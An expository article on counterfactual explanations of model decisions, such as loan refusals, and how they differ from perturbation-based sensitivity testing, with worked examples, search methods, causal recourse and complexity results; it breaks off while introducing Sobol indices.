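# Counterfactual explanations of AI decisions and how they differ from perturbation-based sensitivity testing

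## Two questions one can ask of a decision model

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives a typical example, in which a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Lenders, employers, universities and hospitals now leave many such decisions to models fitted to past cases. These models can contain millions of adjustable numbers, and listing them would not help a rejected applicant. A counterfactual explanation uses only facts about the applicant.

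Perturbation-based sensitivity testing is older than counterfactual explanation and comes from engineering and the environmental sciences. An analyst changes a model's inputs according to a plan, runs the model on each changed input and records how the output changes. The two methods are easy to confuse because both involve altering an input and observing the output. But they answer different questions, and the answer to one can mislead someone who was asking the other.

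A *decision model* is a function that turns an input into a score, then applies a threshold to the score to produce a decision. The input is a list of *features*, such as a person's income, savings and age. The set of all possible inputs is the *decision space*. The model divides this space into regions, and every input within a region receives the same decision. The *decision boundary* is where the regions meet. One can draw the regions on paper when there are two features, but with two hundred, people need another way to find out where the regions lie.

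The notation in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) makes the difference between the two questions easy to see. Write h for the model, with h(x) = 0 for an unfavourable decision and h(x) = 1 for a favourable one. Given a refused input x, any input x′ with h(x′) ≠ h(x) is a counterfactual instance. There may be infinitely many of these, so the definition adds a cost for moving from x to x′ and picks out the x′ that

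minimises cost(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x).

To find a *counterfactual explanation*, the analyst fixes a decision first and then looks for an input that produces it. In a *perturbation test*, the analyst chooses inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ before seeing any output, then records the model's outputs h(x₁), h(x₂), …, h(xₙ).

Excel has a tool for each question. According to Microsoft's *Introduction to What-If Analysis*, a Data Table takes a list of input values and fills in the results. With Goal Seek, the user specifies a result and Excel looks for an input that produces it, such as the interest rate at which a borrower could pay off a given sum over a given term with a given monthly payment. A counterfactual explanation is like Goal Seek, except that the new input must also be close to the original one.

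### A lender with two routes to approval

Take a lender who looks at income and savings, both in thousands. The lender approves a loan if income is at least 50. The lender also approves if income is at least 42 and savings lie between 10 and 30, both ends included. An applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 6, and the lender refuses. (The ceiling on savings is odd. No loan officer would write it down as policy, but a model fitted to past loans can contain a kink like that without anyone having noticed it.)

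On paper, with income running to the right and savings running upwards, the approved region is everything from 50 rightwards, plus a rectangular pocket stuck to its left side. A few points from the decision space show the shape:

| Savings | Income 40 | Income 42 | Income 45 | Income 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | refuse | refuse | refuse | approve |
| 10 | refuse | approve | approve | approve |
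| 20 | refuse | approve | approve | approve |
| 30 | refuse | approve | approve | approve |
| 35 | refuse | refuse | refuse | approve |

A *one-at-a-time test* is a perturbation test that changes a single feature and holds the others fixed. An analyst who runs one starting from this applicant sees only the top row and left-hand column of the table. The decision never changes down the column, however large the savings, and it changes once along the row, at an income of 50. The analyst will probably report that savings make no difference and that the applicant needs another 10 of income. The claim about savings is true at an income of exactly 40, but it is false as a description of the lender's rule, because the pocket of approvals lies outside that row and column.

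Finding the nearest approved point requires a measure of distance. Here, the distance is the change in income divided by 10 plus the change in savings divided by 8. An income of 50 is at least 10/10 = 1.0 away. Reaching the pocket takes 2 more of income and 4 more of savings, a distance of 2/10 + 4/8 = 0.7. The nearest approved point is therefore (42, 10), and the explanation for the applicant is "With an income of 42 and savings of 10, you would have got the loan." One query to the model confirms the explanation's *validity*, meaning that the decision does change at that point. Its *minimality* is how close it comes to the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Minimality is perfect under this distance, but if savings were divided by 4, the income-only route would be shorter.

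The counterfactual search therefore finds the joint change that the one-at-a-time test missed. But its explanation doesn't show that an income of 50 would have been enough without any further saving. It also doesn't mention the ceiling. An applicant who followed the advice and raised her income to 45, but went on saving until she had 35, would be refused again without having been warned.

Wachter and colleagues saw the first of these gaps and suggested that several different counterfactuals would often serve people better than the single nearest one. Adding (50, 6) to the list would reveal the other route but not the ceiling, since both points lie below it. An approved borrower with an income of 45 and savings of 28 could learn of the ceiling, because the nearest refusal lies just above savings of 30, at a distance of about 0.25, and Wachter and colleagues want explanations to accompany favourable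 decisions as well as unfavourable ones. But the refused applicant, who needs to know about the ceiling, would not receive that explanation.

Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance-exam score. They then looked for the smallest change that would bring each of five students to the average predicted score. That change included becoming white for the two Black students, but left race unchanged for the three white students. A white student who saw only his own explanation would have found no sign that the prediction used race. Wachter and colleagues correctly conclude that a counterfactual that changes a protected attribute such as race shows that the decision depended on it, but one that leaves the attribute unchanged is not evidence that it was irrelevant.

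A broader perturbation test can find what the one-at-a-time test missed. The full table above is such a test, and it reveals both the pocket and the ceiling, though it takes twenty runs instead of eight. It locates the edges only as finely as its steps allow. The table includes a column for 42 because the rule was already known; an analyst who stepped from 40 to 45 would learn only that the edge lies somewhere between them. Full grids also quickly become too large to run. Twenty features at five values each make about 95 trillion combinations, so with realistic models the analyst has to choose which parts of the decision space to leave untested.

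### Where the two methods come from

Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs, grew out of experiments on real things. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) suggests 1905 as a starting date, when Karl Pearson proposed a measure of association for variables without a straight-line relation. Its next milestone is Ronald Fisher's work on experimental design in the 1920s and 1930s. Factorial designs, which vary several factors at several levels and so reveal their interactions, spread in the 1950s. The lender's table is a small factorial design. In the 1980s, computing power let researchers experiment on simulations as they had in laboratories, drawing random combinations of inputs and running the model on each.

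This led to a distinction between *local* analysis, which examines a model around one reference input, and *global* analysis, which varies all the inputs together across their ranges. The one-at-a-time test around a single applicant is local. Tarantola and colleagues complain that operational research mostly varies one factor at a time and so overlooks factors that alter the best solution only in combination, as happened with the lender. Their survey of some 16,500 publications found that global methods account for roughly a fifth. The habit seems to persist. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of research on valuing the freedom to delay, expand or drop an investment, found local approaches in 94 per cent of its sample. Neither survey covers tests of automated decisions about people, so the figures reflect analysts' usual practice and don't measure how often anyone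 has misread a credit model.

The idea of a nearest change comes instead from philosophy. In 1973 David Lewis proposed that "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in the closest possible world in which A holds. By "closest" he meant most similar, and critics asked in what respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) recounts an objection from Kit Fine. If Nixon had pressed a button to launch nuclear missiles, there would have been a nuclear war. But Lewis's theory seems to make that statement false, because a world in which Nixon presses the button and a short circuit stops the launch is far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis answered in 1979 with a ranked list of criteria for similarity, and philosophers then found counterexamples to it. He had never considered vagueness a defect in his theory, because counterfactual sentences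 are themselves vague.

A lender who has to explain a decision in a letter needs a definite measure of closeness. Wachter and colleagues kept Lewis's idea of the closest possible world but defined closeness as a distance computed from the features. This turned the old dispute about similarity into a dispute about which distance to use, which they left open. Lewis starts with a supposition and asks what would follow from it, whereas they start with the outcome a person wants and look for the nearest supposition that would produce it.

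Before Wachter and colleagues, David Martens and Foster Provost had explained why a classifier labelled a web page as adult content by finding words whose removal would change the label. Wachter and colleagues call that work the closest forerunner of their own and extend the idea to tables of numbers, where a feature can be increased as well as removed. They also point out that researchers in image recognition had long computed much the same thing when they looked for adversarial perturbations, the smallest alterations to a picture that change its label. Despite the name, an adversarial perturbation is found by a search and is unrelated to perturbation tests in the sense used here.

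Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Position Paper* that practically every technique for interpreting machine-learning models is sensitivity analysis under a newer label. They include counterfactual explanations and *feature attributions*, which assign each feature a number for its share in a model's output (LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods). They have a good case about how the techniques work, since all of them relate changes in input to changes in output, and about their history, since machine learning reinvented several tools that other fields already had. Sensitivity analysis even includes a technique, Monte Carlo filtering, that seems to work backwards from outputs to inputs. The analyst runs a model on random inputs, separates the runs whose outputs fall in a region of interest from the rest, and identifies which inputs made the difference.

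Monte Carlo filtering and counterfactual search are related, but they differ in how they choose inputs and what they produce. Monte Carlo filtering draws its inputs first, sorts them afterwards, and produces a ranking of the factors that matter, which describes the model. A counterfactual search can use each output to choose the next input, and it produces an altered version of one person's case. Whether both count as sensitivity analysis is a question of naming, and someone who has to decide what to do next will care more about which of these results they have.

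### Counterfactuals about the model and about the world

"With an income of 42 and savings of 10, you would have got the loan" can mean that the model outputs an approval when given those two numbers. It can also mean that the applicant would actually get the loan if her life had gone differently, or if it goes differently from now on.

*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares causal inference with counterfactual explanation, two fields that use the word "counterfactual". It treats a counterfactual as a sentence with an IF part, which is untrue or unrealised, and a THEN part, which gives the outcome. In causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments and policies, researchers choose the IF and estimate the THEN. For example, they might estimate how patients who took a drug would have fared without it. In counterfactual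 explanation, they choose the THEN and search for an IF that would produce it. By that criterion, a perturbation test is like causal inference, since the analyst chooses the IF and observes the THEN. But perturbation tests and counterfactual explanations are both about a fixed model, while causal inference is about the world.

Nobody can observe the same patient at the same moment with and without the drug, so researchers rely on averages over groups and on assumptions that the data cannot fully test. But anyone with access to a model can run it on both (40, 6) and (42, 10) and compare the results, provided that it always gives the same output for the same input. This comparison gives certainty only about the model. As Shmueli and colleagues stress, a predictive model picks up correlations in its training data, and these need not match the causes in the outside world.

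A small example from Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, shows how the two readings come apart even when everyone knows the model's rule exactly. A different lender grants a loan when income exceeds spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 and the lender refuses. Treat the two features as independent, and the fix is to raise income by 0.5. But people who earn more tend to spend more. Say spending rises by α for every extra unit of income. Then a raise of δ widens the gap by only δ(1 − α), and the applicant needs

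δ = 0.5 / (1 − α).

If she spends half of each extra unit of income, she needs a raise of 1, twice what she expected from the simple counterfactual. If α is 1 or more, no raise will be enough. The counterfactual was still correct about the model, which would have approved a form showing an income of 1.5 and spending of 0.5. But she could not have produced that form by earning more, because her spending would have risen too.

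A counterfactual is *plausible* if the altered input resembles cases in the data, and *actionable* if the person concerned could bring the change about. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reports the objection that a counterfactual identifies what would have to change but not how to change it, and that it often ignores links such as the effect of income on savings. For example, a better-paid job might also increase our first applicant's savings, or the course she takes to qualify for it might use them up. We can't tell which from the point (42, 10).

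Circumstances can also change between a decision and a second attempt. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a student who fails an exam, hears that going to office hours would help, goes, and retakes the exam two weeks later. Her ability is presumably much the same, but her sleep and stress are not, so the two attempts differ in more than whether she went to office hours. Plečko and colleagues criticise earlier causal work for treating the result of acting on advice as an exact counterfactual of the original case.

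Wachter and colleagues knew that they were treating features as independent, and defended this on the grounds that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson. They also had in mind a use that needs no causal model, in which a person who receives a counterfactual checks whether the lender had the facts right. If a clerk typed 40 where the payslip shows 42, correcting the entry does not change anyone's savings, so it is reasonable to assume independence. The defence works for finding errors and, up to a point, for contesting a decision. The example of the spending applicant shows that it is much weaker for advice about the future, which was another of the purposes they set for explanations.

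Perturbation tests have the same limitation. Scholbeck and colleagues acknowledge that a predictive model cannot show whether a feature changes the actual outcome without additional assumptions, such as a diagram of what causes what. In the top row of the lender's table, the analyst holds savings at 6 and raises income from 40 to 50. The model accepts each of these inputs, whether or not the applicant could get from one to the next.

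## How a counterfactual is searched for and chosen

To find the nearest input that receives a different decision, Wachter and colleagues minimise a sum over x′ while gradually raising the number λ:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered input x′, and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalizes missing that score. The second is the distance from the original input x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to that distance.

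For the distance, they divide the absolute change in each feature by that feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD) and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how much a feature varies between people. If five borrowers have savings of 2, 6, 14, 22 and 40, the median is 14, their distances from it are 12, 8, 0, 8 and 26, and the median of those distances is 8. Dividing by the MAD makes a change of 8 in savings count as 1. If the borrower with 40 had 400 instead, the MAD would still be 8, so a few extreme cases do not distort the scale.

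An example with one feature shows why λ has to rise. Suppose a score is income divided by 100, and an applicant with an income of 40 needs a score of 0.5. If the MAD of income is 10, the sum is λ(income/100 − 0.5)² + (income − 40)/10, and its minimum is at an income of 50 − 500/λ. With λ at 50, the minimum is at 40, so the search doesn't move from the applicant's actual income. The minimum rises to 45 with λ at 100, 49 at 500, and 49.9 at 5,000. The search approaches the required score but never reaches it, so the analyst has to accept a small miss or aim slightly past the threshold. Wachter and colleagues looked for inputs that would give women in a diabetes dataset a risk score of 0.5, and the examples they printed had scores of 0.51.

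The whole search goes like this:

1. Choose the required score and a small λ, and give x′ random starting values.
2. Calculate how the sum would change if each feature rose slightly (these slopes form the *gradient*), and move x′ a short way downhill. Repeat until it settles. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a standard program for training neural networks. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit the data, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the input changes.
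3. Raise λ and minimise again, until the score is close enough to y′.
4. Start again from other random values, because a search can settle in a dip that is not the lowest one. Keep the best result. The others can serve as alternative explanations.
5. Put the chosen input to the model and check that the decision does change.

An unrestricted search can propose invalid values for features that have only a few possible values. In the law-school data, race was coded as 0 for white students and 1 for Black students, but the search proposed values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then kept the counterfactual closer to the student's original data.

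### The distance decides the answer

The lender from the first section approves incomes of at least 50, and also incomes of at least 42 with savings between 10 and 30. With savings divided by 8, the joint route from (40, 6) to (42, 10) had a distance of 0.7, shorter than the income-only route to (50, 6), which had a distance of 1. If savings are divided by s instead, the joint route has a distance of 2/10 + 4/s. The two routes tie at s = 5, and the income-only route is shorter for any smaller s.

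If s is the MAD, it depends on the lender's other customers. Two lenders with the same rule could therefore give this applicant different advice if one lender's customers have more similar savings. If more than half of a lender's customers have no savings, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero.

The choice of route also depends on how the changes are combined. If we square each scaled change before adding them up, the joint route is chosen for any s above about 4.1. A lender with s = 4.5 would therefore recommend the joint route using squared changes, but the other route using absolute changes.

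Squaring also tends to spread a change over many features. Suppose a simpler lender adds savings to twice the income and approves totals of 100 or more. Our applicant's total is 86, which is 14 points short. With absolute changes divided by 10 for income and 8 for savings, gaining a point adds 0.05 to the distance through income and 0.125 through savings, so the nearest approved input raises income by 7 and leaves savings unchanged. With squared changes, the first small change in any feature adds almost nothing to the distance, and the nearest approved input has about 6.0 more income and 1.9 more savings. Wachter and colleagues preferred absolute changes because an explanation that alters one or two features is easier to understand.

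Their law-school experiment, which used the same model throughout, shows how a poor choice of distance can produce an unrealistic counterfactual. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an entrance-exam score of 18.3. Under the plain squared distance, the nearest input with an average predicted score had grades of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4, and an exam score of 20.6. Exam scores have a much wider range than grades, so even a very large change in grades added relatively little to the distance. After they adjusted for the spread of each feature, the answer became 2.9 and 34.1. With absolute changes divided by the MAD, the grades stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. They call the MAD distance a sensible first choice that people should adapt to the case, and I see no reason in their results to treat it as more than that.

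### Other ways to search

Gradient search follows the slope of a model's output, but many models have no slope to follow. The lender's rule is flat almost everywhere. A slightly higher income usually changes nothing, so the gradient doesn't show which way to search. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes/no questions, have the same problem.

A *genetic search* needs only the model's outputs. It starts with a population of altered inputs, ranks them by validity and distance, discards the worst, and makes new ones by combining features from the survivors and changing a few at random. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) describes gradient methods as extremely popular and genetic methods as the usual choice for tree-based models and for categorical features such as occupation. Neither method can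 guarantee that the counterfactual it finds is the nearest one.

For some models, *integer programming* can prove that no permitted change would alter the decision. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018), Ustun and colleagues worked with linear models, which add up weighted features as the points lender does. They listed the permitted changes to each feature in discrete steps, required the new total to pass the threshold, and used a standard solver to find the easiest combination. The solver either returns the best combination on that grid or proves that none passes. If our applicant could add at most 5 to her income and 3 to her savings, she could gain at most 13 of the 14 points she needs, and the solver would prove that she couldn't get approved. When a gradient search fails, a longer search might still have succeeded.

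Choosing by nearness alone can also produce an input that resembles no real person. To avoid this, *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) restricts the search to real records. It links each record to others within a set distance and removes links that represent impossible changes, such as a fall in age. Each remaining link is weighted by its length multiplied by a factor that grows where data are scarce. A standard route-finding algorithm then looks for the path with the lowest total weight from the applicant to a record that the model approves with enough confidence and that lies among enough similar records. If few past customers resembled (42, 10) but many lay between our applicant and (44, 14), *FACE* might choose (44, 14) even though it is farther away.

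The path FACE finds is meant to show that people could make the change gradually, but it joins records of different people, so any one person may never have followed it. A common implementation of FACE also needs memory that grows with the square of the number of records, so 30,000 records require a table of 900 million cells. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used only a sample of the data for this reason.

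Other methods search inside a generative model, which learns to produce new records like those in the data. One type, the variational autoencoder, compresses each record into a short list of numbers, its position in a *latent space*, and can decode such a list back into a record. A method called CCHVAE looks for a counterfactual by decoding positions near the applicant's and running the decision model on the resulting records. This can produce combinations of values that no past customer had, but it tends to avoid absurd ones. However, records that are close in the latent space may not be close in income and savings, and how realistic the counterfactual is depends on how well the generative model has learned the data.

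Several of these older methods are still in use. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen methods, including Wachter's search and CCHVAE, on eighteen datasets and found that none was best on every measure. Wachter's search was among the methods that stayed closest to the original input, and it took under a second, while the slowest method took more than 470 seconds. On tasks where the model predicts a number, Wachter's search was about nine times as fast as its only competitor, with similar accuracy. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) builds on FACE's idea of a path through likely cases.

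### Choosing a set of answers

A single counterfactual may ask for something the applicant can't do. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together by minimising

(1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K).

The first two terms serve the same purpose as Wachter's, but the penalty yloss differs. A squared penalty with a target of 1 keeps pushing the score upwards long after it passes a threshold of 0.5. DiCE instead uses a *hinge loss*, which falls to zero once the model gives the desired decision a probability of about 0.73.

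The last term rewards variety among the counterfactuals. It uses det(K), the determinant of a matrix of their pairwise similarities, Kᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is zero if they are identical and approaches 1 as D grows.

The table below applies this to our applicant, assuming that the model approves every point with a score high enough to make yloss zero. DiCE averages the scaled changes over the features instead of adding them, which halves the distances used so far. The weights, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, are the defaults in InterpretML's published code, *dice pytorch*.

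| Pair of counterfactuals | Mean distance from applicant | det(K) | Sum to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (42, 10) and (43, 10) | 0.375 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| (42, 10) and (50, 6) | 0.425 | 0.63 | −0.42 |
| (42, 10) and (57, 6) | 0.600 | 0.75 | −0.45 |

The near-duplicates in the top row rank last, as they should, and the second pair covers both of the applicant's routes. But the third pair ranks higher still, even though an income of 57 gains her nothing more than an income of 50 would. Mothilal and colleagues kept the distance term because they knew that a search for variety could produce needlessly large changes, but the example shows that the default weights don't always prevent them. DiCE is still often used for comparison, for instance in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026).

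A search that chooses the best counterfactual for each person separately can also treat similar people differently. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two applicants with comparable finances, one of whom is told to earn 10,000 more while the other is told to find a co-signer and improve his credit score. The paper's search method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program earns more reward when similar individuals and different demographic groups receive comparable options.

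### Changes that a person can make

A person's ability to reverse a decision by changing something is usually called *recourse*. The simplest way to make a counterfactual actionable is to restrict the search. An analyst can hold some features constant, such as place of birth, allow others, such as age, to change in only one direction, and set limits on the rest. DiCE accepts these kinds of restrictions, and Ustun and colleagues built them into their list of permitted changes.

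Such limits can rule out every counterfactual. If our applicant's income cannot change, no counterfactual exists for her, because the lender refuses every applicant with an income of 40, whatever their savings. She needs to know that, and she would not learn it from an explanation that ignored the limit.

Limits on individual features don't account for dependencies between features. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual in which a person has a higher degree and a lower age. Each value is possible on its own, but a person can't become younger while earning a degree. They propose discarding such counterfactuals after the search.

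Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues went further in 2020 and searched over actions instead of inputs. As Plečko and colleagues restate the problem, the analyst chooses which features R to act on and which values r to give them, so as to

minimise cost(R = r) subject to P(approval after setting R = r | v) ≥ t,

where v stands for the person's present features and t for the required chance of success. To calculate that chance, the analyst needs a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on others and on unobserved factors. An action replaces one equation with a chosen value, and its effects then pass through the remaining equations.

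Suppose that half of any rise in our applicant's income goes into her savings. An income rise of 8 then takes her to (48, 10), which the lender approves, while an income-only counterfactual requires a rise of 10. The causal link makes approval easier to reach here, but it made approval harder in the earlier example, where the applicant's spending grew with her income. Without the causal equations, an analyst can't tell whether the income-only answer is too large or too small.

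Those equations are hard to obtain. Plečko and colleagues describe two causal models that no amount of ordinary data can distinguish. In story form, half of all applicants have taken a course, and a lender approves anyone with a rating of at least 1. Without the course, an applicant's rating is U, a hidden personal factor that follows a bell curve around zero. With the course, the rating is 1 + U in the first model and 1 − U in the second. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the ratings of course-takers have the same distribution in both models, and even an experiment that assigned the course at random would give the same results. But for someone whose rating is 0.5 without the course, the first model predicts that taking it would raise the rating to 1.5 and lead to approval, while the second predicts that the rating would stay at 0.5 and the lender would refuse again.

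Karimi and colleagues offered two ways around this. An analyst can assume that hidden factors simply add to the outcome, which rules out the second model, or can settle for average effects, which are less specific to the person. Both approaches are still part of current work, but it may not be possible to test the first one's assumption with the data.

Later researchers have changed the goal of recourse or relaxed its assumptions. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) compares Wachter's and Karimi's approaches with improvement-focused recourse, which looks for actions that improve the outcome the model is meant to predict, such as repayment, and not only the model's decision. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) still assumes that the causal model is known. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) instead starts from a family of possible causal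 diagrams and looks for actions that work across them, but it reports that fully robust recourse is impossible.

### How hard it is to find the nearest counterfactual

A single query to the model shows whether a counterfactual is valid, but proving that it is the nearest one requires ruling out every closer input, and thirty yes/no features allow more than a billion inputs. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No such algorithm exists for *NP-hard* problems unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe but nobody has disproved.

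Artelt and colleagues collected the known results on how hard it is to find the nearest counterfactual. The search takes polynomial time for linear models, single decision trees and models in which raising a feature can only push the decision one way. It is NP-hard for neural networks built from ReLU units (the common type that outputs zero for negative inputs) and for models that combine many trees. Requiring the counterfactual to be plausible can make the search hard even for linear models if a neural network judges plausibility.

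Artelt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best counterfactual is hard. If P ≠ NP, then for any polynomial p(n), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value of Wachter's sum within a factor of 2^p(n) of the minimum. The result covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and n nodes, averages of decision trees with n nodes in total, and nearest-neighbour models of size n, which predict from the most similar past cases. It assumes yes/no inputs, a squared penalty for missing the target score, and a penalty for changing the inputs that is bounded by a polynomial in n.

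The proofs start from 3-SAT, an NP-hard problem that asks whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a given logical formula. They use a model that can reach the required score only if the formula has a solution. If the weight on the penalty for change is small enough, the minimum of the sum is tiny when a solution exists and far larger when none does. Even a very crude approximation of that minimum would therefore distinguish the two cases and solve 3-SAT.

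The theorem's factor applies to the whole sum, including the penalty for a missed score, so it does not mean that the counterfactuals people receive are exponentially too far away. Artelt and colleagues cite an older result that does concern distance. For ReLU networks with n neurons, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest change unless P = NP. All these theorems are about the worst case, so they don't show how well a search does on a typical credit model, and Artelt and colleagues note that imperfect searches often give useful answers. The approximation theorems also don't cover continuous features such as exact income, and nobody has yet published hardness results for causal recourse.

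A lender with a neural network can therefore truthfully tell an applicant that a particular change would have been enough, but usually not that it was the smallest such change. If the law or the lender's own policy required the lender to identify the smallest change, a linear model or a single decision tree would be safer.

### Requirements that cannot all hold

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, set out nine properties that one might want from an explanation method and prove that some of them conflict. Faster computers would not remove this limit. In their framework, an explanation E is a set of feature values, and a method may return several explanations, or none, for an input x.

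| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every input gets at least one explanation |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Inputs with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | E contains only values that x already has |
| Coreness | E contains only values shared by every input with x's decision |
| Sceptical Validity | Changing exactly the values in E, to any others, always changes the decision |
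| Novelty | E contains only values that x does not have |
| Strong Validity | No input that contains E receives x's decision |
| Weak Validity | Putting E into x changes the decision |

No method can satisfy Success together with any of these combinations:

- Non-Triviality and Coreness
- Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
- Novelty and Strong Validity
- Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
- Feasibility and Weak Validity
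- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

The theorem assumes a finite number of features, each with two or more but finitely many values, and a model with at least two possible decisions, each given to at least one input. A method satisfies an axiom only if it does so for every such model and every input. A conflict therefore means that the axioms can't all be satisfied for some model, though they might be for a particular lender's model. The Success axiom appears in every conflict because a method that never returned anything would satisfy the other eight.

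Some of the conflicts follow almost directly from the definitions. For example, an explanation made only of values that x has and only of values that x lacks must be empty. The conflict between Success, Novelty and Strong Validity is more informative. Suppose a model has two yes/no features and approves an applicant when exactly one of them is "yes". An applicant with two noes would be approved if she changed either one, so she can have an explanation that works for her. But neither "yes" guarantees approval regardless of the other feature, because the model refuses applicants with two.

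Amgoud and Cooper show that the axioms separate five types of counterfactual. Some types list current values whose loss would change the decision, and others list new values that would change it. Each group includes types that explain a single case and types that explain a whole class of decisions. Methods that pick the nearest input under a distance measure, including Wachter's, all produce the same type, which gives new values that change the decision in the case at hand but are not guaranteed to do so in any other.

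The nearest counterfactual can stop working if another feature changes. Suppose an applicant to the original lender has an income of 42 and savings of 6. Her nearest counterfactual is savings of 10, at a distance of 0.5, but the lender would reject her even with those savings if her income fell to 40. An income of 50 is farther away, at 0.8, but the lender would approve her whatever her savings.

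## How perturbation tests map a model's decisions

A nearest counterfactual is one point on the other side of the decision boundary. A perturbation test can locate other parts of the boundary, but its results depend heavily on choices the analyst makes beforehand: which features to vary, over what range and with what distribution, whether to vary them one at a time or together, and how many queries to run.

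A feature's measured importance also depends on which other features the model takes as inputs. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) compares two functions that always give the same output. One returns w₂ and the other multiplies w₁ by w₃, so w₁ has no influence in the first and is essential in the second. Similarly, the measured importance of income could change if a lender replaced savings with the ratio of savings to income, even if every applicant got the same decision as before.

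The range and distribution of the inputs determine which applicants the results describe. If incomes are spread evenly from 20 to 80 and savings are spread evenly from 0 to 40, independently of each other, the lender's model from the first section approves 56.7 per cent of applicants. Applicants with incomes of 50 or more account for 50 percentage points of that total, and those in the pocket (incomes from 42 to 50 with savings from 10 to 30) account for the other 6.7.

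### Grids and Morris screening

With d features and k values for each, a one-at-a-time test takes 1 + d(k − 1) queries and a full grid takes kᵈ. In 1991 Max Morris proposed a compromise between them, which repeats the one-at-a-time test from many random starting points. The analyst rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1, divides it into a few levels, and follows a path on which each step changes one feature by a fixed amount Δ. Each step gives an *elementary effect*,

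Eᵢ = [f(x with feature i raised by Δ) − f(x)] / Δ.

A path needs d + 1 queries and gives one elementary effect per feature, so r paths need r(d + 1) queries. For each feature, the analyst then calculates μ*, the average size of its elementary effects, and σ, their standard deviation. If μ* is close to zero, the feature seems negligible. A large μ* with a small σ suggests a steady, additive effect. A large σ suggests a curved effect or an interaction, but the method can't distinguish the two. According to *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015), Morris used three or four paths, and later researchers have discussed 10 to 50.

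Morris screening can work well with very few runs. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, applied it to a ten-input model of how materials respond to load. With 44 runs, it identified the same three inputs that an analysis requiring far more computation ranked highest. *Mathematical modeling and sensitivity analysis of hypoxia-activated drugs* (2025) uses Morris screening instead of variance-based methods because it needs fewer runs.

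On the lender's rule, it can miss the effect of savings entirely. Suppose the analyst uses four levels for income, 20, 40, 60 and 80, and sets Δ to two thirds of the range. Every income step then goes from 20 to 60 or from 40 to 80 and changes the decision, so income has an effect of 1/(2/3) = 1.5 each time. Savings show no effect, because the pocket lies between incomes of 40 and 60. The analyst would conclude that income has a constant effect and savings have none, and adding paths on the same grid would not correct this.

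A six-level grid does include an income of 44. With Δ at three fifths of the range, raising savings from 0 to 24 at that income changes a denial to an approval, while raising them from 16 to 40 changes an approval to a denial. These effects cancel in an ordinary average, which is why μ* uses absolute values. Over the whole grid, μ* for savings is 0.19. A seven-level grid misses the pocket again because its nearest incomes are 40 and 50.

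### Sobol indices

Variance-based methods ask how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each feature. For independent features, Ilya Sobol's *first-order index* is

Sᵢ = Var[E(Y | Xᵢ)] / Var(Y),

where Y is the output and E(Y | Xᵢ) is its average when feature i is fixed and all the others vary. The *total index* also includes every interaction that involves the feature:

Sₜᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

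where X₋ᵢ stands for all the features except i.

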